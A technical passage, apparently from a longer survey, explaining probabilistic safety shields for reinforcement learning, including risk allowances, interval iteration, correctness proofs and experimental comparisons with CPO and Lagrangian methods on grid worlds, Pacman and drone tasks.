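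To find the lists, Junges and colleagues use an SMT solver, which searches for values that satisfy a logical formula, or a mixed-integer linear program, in which some variables must be whole numbers. An SMT solver is not a linear program, so the 2025 claim is not quite right historically. But both methods are used for problems that are generally harder than ordinary linear programs, so they do not remove the difficulty of scaling.

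Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues introduced shields under that name in 2018, for rules that a system must never break. Their shield tracks the rule with an automaton and allows an action only if the agent can still keep the rule whatever happens next. *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2024) describes how the shield can also reject the agent's proposed actions until it proposes a safe one. In 2020 Nils Jansen and colleagues extended shields to probabilities. According to Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, that version does not formally guarantee the policy's safety and can exceed the limit in practice.

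A shield that evaluates each action separately can let small risks add up. To limit the risk of a whole run, a shield has to track how much risk the agent has already taken.

### Bounding the unavoidable risk

The 2025 method first computes β(s), the lowest failure probability that any policy can achieve from state s. It is 1 in unsafe states, and in all others it satisfies

β(s) = min_a Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) β(s′).

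This equation does not include rewards. A linear program can solve it, but value iteration is usually faster. Ordinary value iteration starts from 0 in every safe state and increases toward the solution, so stopping early gives a lower bound, but the shield needs an upper bound.

Suppose a machine fails with probability 0.01 at each step, finishes with probability 0.01, and otherwise continues. The controller has no choices to make. The true failure probability is 0.5, but after ten sweeps value iteration has reached only 0.09, so the machine would look safe under a limit of 0.1.

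*Interval iteration* runs a second calculation that starts at 1 and approaches the true value from above. After ten sweeps this upper bound is 0.91, so the true value lies between 0.09 and 0.91. After 100 sweeps the interval is 0.43 to 0.57, and after 500 the two ends agree to four decimal places. The method stops when the gap is smaller than a chosen ε.

The calculation from above can stop before it reaches β if the controller can stay in some states forever. In the earlier three-state example, each try succeeds with probability 0.08 and fails with probability 0.02, and the controller can also wait. Waiting forever carries no risk, so β is 0, but the upper value stops falling at 0.2, the risk of trying until the run ends. The algorithm has to find such groups of states in advance and treat them separately. This is simple in the test problems of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues.

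Two other algorithms also give reliable bounds. *Sound value iteration* derives them from the probability that a run is still undecided after a given number of steps. *Optimistic value iteration* runs the ordinary method, guesses slightly higher values and checks the guess with further sweeps. None of the three is always the fastest. In each case, the shield needs values that one more sweep would not raise:

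min_a Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) β(s′) ≤ β(s) for every safe state s.

### Carrying a risk allowance

The shield then attaches to each state a number q, the highest failure probability it still permits from there. The run starts with q = p, the designer's limit. At each step the agent chooses a probability π(a) for each action and an allowance α(s′) for each possible next state. The shield accepts the choice only if

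- Σ_a π(a) Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) α(s′) ≤ q
- α(s′) ≥ β(s′) for every possible next state s′.

Suppose the agent has a risk allowance of 0.1 and two next states are equally likely. It can give both states 0.1, or one state 0.2 and the other 0, since 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.1. The uneven split makes sense if taking a risk in the first state earns more reward and the second state has a completely safe route. If the lowest achievable risk in the second state is instead 0.04, the agent must give it at least 0.04, and the first state can get at most 0.16.

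An unsafe state always needs an allowance of 1, which is how taking a risk uses up the budget. In the three-state example with a limit of 0.1, a try leads to failure with probability 0.02 and leaves the state unchanged with probability 0.9. Success needs no allowance. After a try that settles nothing, the agent can therefore keep

α = (q − 0.02) / 0.9.

The allowance starts at 0.1 and falls to 0.089, 0.077, 0.063, 0.048, 0.031 and 0.012. The last value is too small for a full try, so the agent can make a seventh try only with probability 0.012/0.02, or 0.59 using the unrounded allowance. This is the countdown policy from the earlier comparison, which succeeds with probability 0.40, and the allowance provides the memory that a stationary policy lacks.

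It also removes the conflict between *a* and *c*. The agent may choose *c* freely after choosing *b*, but after *a* it has less allowance left and can choose *c* only some of the time.

But allowances can rise during a run. The agent that splits 0.1 into 0.2 and 0 is allowed twice the original limit half of the time, so the earlier objection to lotteries also applies.

### Why every policy inside the shield is safe

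The proof shows that from any state with allowance q, the chance of failing within n steps is at most q. This holds for n = 0 because a safe state has not failed and an unsafe one has an allowance of 1. Suppose it holds for n steps. The chance of failing within n + 1 steps is the weighted average of the chances of failing within n steps from the next states. Each of those chances is at most that state's allowance, and the weighted average of the allowances is at most q. The bound therefore holds for every n, and so for an infinite run.

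The argument does not depend on how the agent chooses its actions, so an untrained neural network is as safe as a fully trained one. With a penalty method, however, the agent has to learn to act safely while it learns the task.

The upper bound β ensures that the agent always has a permitted choice. If its allowance in state s is at least β(s), it can take the action that minimizes the weighted β and give each next state s′ an allowance of exactly β(s′). With a lower bound, the agent may have no permitted choice. If the shield used 0.09 for the machine that fails half the time, the agent could arrive there with an allowance of 0.09, and no division of it would satisfy both conditions.

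If the lower end of the starting state's interval is above p, no policy can meet the limit. The method can therefore detect when this is the case, as a linear program can.

With exact values of β, the best policy in the shield earns as much as the best safe policy, including policies with memory, because the agent can copy any safe policy by assigning each next state that policy's failure probability from there. With an approximate β, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the best reward in the shield approaches the optimum as the error shrinks, provided that some policy has a failure probability strictly below p. Otherwise, even a slight overestimate of β could make the starting state look infeasible. They give no convergence rate, and they don't prove that a learning algorithm will find the good policy that exists inside the shield.

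In the implementation, the neural network outputs two actions and a set of allowances. Two actions are enough because a single limit never requires mixing more than two. If the preferred action fits within the allowance, the shield uses it alone. If only the second fits, the shield mixes in as much of the first as the allowance permits. If neither fits, the shield substitutes a permitted combination.

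### From 81 states to 100,000

The tests used a streaming problem, several grid worlds and a version of the game Pacman.

| Problem | States | Actions | Steps per run | Permitted risk | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour bomb, small grid | 81 | 4 | 100 | 5% | 25,000 |
| Colour bomb, large grid | 900 | 4 | 250 | 5% | 100,000 |
| Bridge crossing, two versions | 400 | 4 | 600 | 1% | 200,000 |
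| Media streaming | 462 | 2 | 40 | 0.1% | 25,000 |
| Pacman | over 100,000 | 5 | 1,000 | 1% | 500,000 |

In the grid worlds, the agent has to reach a goal without stepping on a bomb or falling into lava, and some of its moves go astray at random. In the streaming problem, the agent fails if it uses a fast connection in more than 20 of the 40 steps, so the state includes a count of these uses.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues trained their shielded agent with PPO, a policy gradient algorithm, and compared it with unshielded PPO, PPO-Lagrangian and CPO. The shielded agent stayed within its limit throughout training in every problem. In the bomb and bridge problems, its reward reached or came very close to the maximum of 1. It learned slightly more slowly than unshielded PPO in most problems and much more slowly in the bridge problem, where the unshielded agent took the dangerous direct route.

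CPO and PPO-Lagrangian seemed to learn the constraints, but neither earned a good reward on every problem. In an easier test with a permitted risk of 50%, CPO solved the small bomb grid and the streaming problem, though it took much longer than the shielded agent, while PPO-Lagrangian solved neither. In the bridge problems and the large bomb grid, neither algorithm converged within a million steps.

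The shield had the exact safety dynamics from the start, while CPO and PPO-Lagrangian had to learn what was dangerous from their own failures. The results therefore reflect the benefit of knowing the dynamics at least as much as the benefit of the shield. A planner with the same knowledge would have been a fairer comparison.

### Does the gain come from dropping linear programming?

The experiments include no linear program, timed or otherwise. For the statement that linear programming scales poorly, the paper relies on a textbook.

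For Pacman, a linear program for β would have about 100,000 unknowns and 500,000 inequalities. Omidi and colleagues used a workstation to solve their pendulum program, which had nearly as many unknowns and 13 times as many inequalities. Linear programming could therefore probably have computed the Pacman shield too, although the model-checking benchmarks suggest that value iteration is the better choice.

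Leaving the rewards out of the safety calculation reduces computation much more. In Pacman the agent collects coins, and a complete state records which coins remain. Even 100 coins would multiply the number of states by about 10³⁰. The ghost's movements do not depend on the coins, so the shield only has to track the positions and directions of the agent and the ghost. PPO then trains a neural network to collect coins. A linear program for the whole constrained problem would have to include the coins, because the reward depends on them. This separation of safety and reward is the best argument Hamel-De le Court and colleagues give for their method over those based on linear programming. "AlwaysSafe" also used a smaller model for safety, but this did not make its linear program smaller.

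The separation preserves the guarantee of safety but not of optimality, because PPO may converge to a much worse policy than the optimum that a linear program would find.

Several of the original difficulties remain. The computer still has to store a value for every state of the safety model. The learning problem also grows, because each state now includes a continuous allowance and each choice includes an allowance for every possible next state. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues acknowledge that this may slow learning. They also say that assuming the safety dynamics are known is a strong assumption, though most earlier shields made it too.

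### Shields built from data

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, relaxes this assumption. It estimates the safety dynamics from recorded or simulated transitions and replaces each transition probability with a set of plausible values. The shield then uses the worst case at every step. It computes β for the least favourable probabilities in the sets, and the weighted sum of the allowances must stay within q for all probabilities in the sets.

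This gives a confidence guarantee, meaning that every policy inside the shield meets the failure limit if the sets contain the true probabilities. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that the shield admits every policy that is safe for all the plausible models, so it is no stricter than necessary. Their experiments confirm that a shield built from point estimates alone can let policies exceed the limit.

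The three-state example shows the downside of caution. It uses the interval formula from the first section with a total error probability of 0.1 and assumes the estimates happen to be exactly right.

| Recorded tries | Highest plausible failure chance per try | Tries allowed | True success | True failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.034 | 3, then a fourth with probability 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
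| 1,000,000 | 0.021 | 5, then a sixth with probability 0.97 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Dynamics known | 0.020 | 6, then a seventh with probability 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

If the data come from 10,000 tries on the machine itself, about 200 of them end in failure, and the guarantee does not cover those failures. Collecting the data in a simulator avoids this harm, but the guarantee then applies to the simulator's dynamics rather than the machine's.

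In *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026) address continuous states. They look for a set of states in which the controller can remain for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε, and allow only actions that keep this possible. They assume that transition probabilities are weighted sums of known features, and learn the weights from data. The calculation still puts the states on a grid and adds a margin for the grid's error. Their confidence statement applies to a set fixed in advance. If the same data are used to search for the set, or to update the shield repeatedly during learning, the procedure needs a separate proof of safety.

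### A shield without a model

*ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) uses no model. It trains a neural network, called a *critic*, to estimate the lowest expected future cost of each action. The agent has a cost budget instead of a risk allowance, and the shield mixes in the action that looks safest whenever the agent's choice would exceed the budget.

The guarantee is weaker in two ways. It limits the expected discounted cost, not the probability of failure, and it depends on the critic's accuracy. If the critic's largest error is Δ and the discount factor is γ, the expected cost can exceed the starting budget by up to

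2Δ / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.1 allows an excess of 20, twice the limit of 10 in most of the paper's tests. Nobody can directly check a neural network's largest error over a continuous state space, so the designer does not know how large the excess might be.

The optimality theorem also doesn't apply to this method, except in deterministic environments. The original shield checks that a division of the budget is fair by multiplying each share by the probability of the state that receives it. The new shield has no model to supply these probabilities, so it divides the budget according to the critic's estimates instead. In a deterministic environment, each action leads to only one state, so the budget doesn't need to be divided.

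*ProSh* reports results on six simulated robot tasks, with three random seeds each. Average costs stayed below the limit throughout training in both running tasks, and after a short initial period in the two circling tasks. They also stayed below the limit in the two navigation tasks, but the variation between seeds extended above it in at least one, and the agent received less reward than CPO. Goodall and Belardinelli's earlier shield also works without prior knowledge of the safety dynamics. It predicts whether the agent's actions would lead into an unsafe region and, if so, replaces them with those of a safe backup policy.

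### Ten dimensions without a grid

Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, avoid listing states. Their method works only for systems with known deterministic dynamics, and motor commands must enter the equations of motion linearly, as they do in many vehicles and robots.

The designer starts with a small region around a resting point, such as hovering for a drone, where a simple controller provably keeps the system safe forever. A *backup policy* then learns to return to this region quickly from as far away as possible. Before every action, the method simulates the backup policy for a fixed time ahead. If the simulation reaches the region without an accident, the present state is recoverable. The method then changes the agent's proposed command only as much as needed to keep the system recoverable.

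The learned backup policy needs no separate proof because the simulation tests it from the relevant state. A poor backup policy can recover from fewer states, which restricts the agent but does not make it unsafe. The computation per step grows roughly with the cube of the number of dimensions, whereas the number of grid points grows exponentially.

Yun and colleagues tested a wheeled robot with three state dimensions and a drone with ten: three for position, three for velocity and four for orientation. The drone's desired path was a vertical loop whose top was half a metre above a ceiling it was not allowed to cross, so a safe controller could not follow the path exactly. Each percentage in the table covers 10,000 simulated runs, and the errors are distances from the desired path.

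| Method | Wheeled robot: safe runs | Error | Drone: safe runs | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned backup policy | 100% | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m |
| Hand-designed backup policy | 100% | 0.97 m | 100% | 1.34 m |
| Large fixed penalty | 100% | 1.11 m | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| Lagrangian method | 30.0% | 0.52 m | 58.6% | 1.94 m |
| CPO | 64.2% | 2.51 m | 70.0% | 10.62 m |

Training the drone took about 13 hours on one graphics processor, and each decision took 0.62 milliseconds. When Yun and colleagues removed the safety restriction after training, no run was safe, so the agent had come to rely completely on the restriction. The large fixed penalty worked surprisingly well, though it gave no guarantee and the drone followed the path less closely.

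Ten grid points per dimension would give the drone ten billion states, so this is a real advance in scale. But the theorem assumes an exact model with no randomness, so it doesn't cover wind, worn motors or inaccurate sensors. Yun and colleagues leave uncertain dynamics and hardware tests to future work. The system must also never enter an unsafe state, so a designer cannot accept a small probability of failure, which the shields with allowances permit.

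### One value for reward and safety

In October 2026, Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a method that learns without a known model and aims at the same strict requirement. It assumes an opponent that disturbs the system as harmfully as it can. The designer supplies a margin for each state, which is negative if the state is unsafe. One value function estimates the smallest margin that the current policy will ever have. A second, joint value function adds up rewards but cannot rise above this safety value. With a discount factor close to 1, the rule is roughly

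joint value = min(reward + joint value of the next state, safety value).

If an action leads toward an accident, its safety value is low or negative, and the cap cancels whatever reward the action would bring. The two functions depend on each other, so the algorithm updates the safety value quickly and the joint value slowly.

For finite tables, Rao and colleagues prove convergence to a policy that never leaves the safe states, whatever the opponent does, and earns the most reward among such policies. The proof needs several conditions, including that learning ends close to value functions that already rank safe actions above unsafe ones. The designer must also multiply the margins by a large enough factor, or the cap would reduce the value of safe actions too. If the discount factor is 0.99, the largest reward is 1 and the safety value of the safe policies never falls below 0.1, the required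 factor is about 1,000. Factors this large can make the calculation numerically unstable, so in practice the designer has to find a workable one by trial and error. The theorem does not guarantee safety during training.

The paper's exact calculation uses dynamic programming over the whole table for a two-dimensional system, position and velocity, on a grid of 60,379 states with nine actions. The target lies outside the permitted region, so the controller has to brake in time despite the reward for continuing.

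A version with neural networks learned 11 simulated robot tasks, which in their standard form have between 4 and 27 state dimensions. Over 1,500 test runs per task, the average cost was zero to two decimal places in seven tasks and at most 0.03 in the other four. Lagrangian methods usually had higher costs, though they earned more reward in a few tasks. Rao and colleagues state that the neural approximation breaks the strict guarantee, so their proof covers the table with two dimensions but not the robot tasks, for which the evidence is only experimental.
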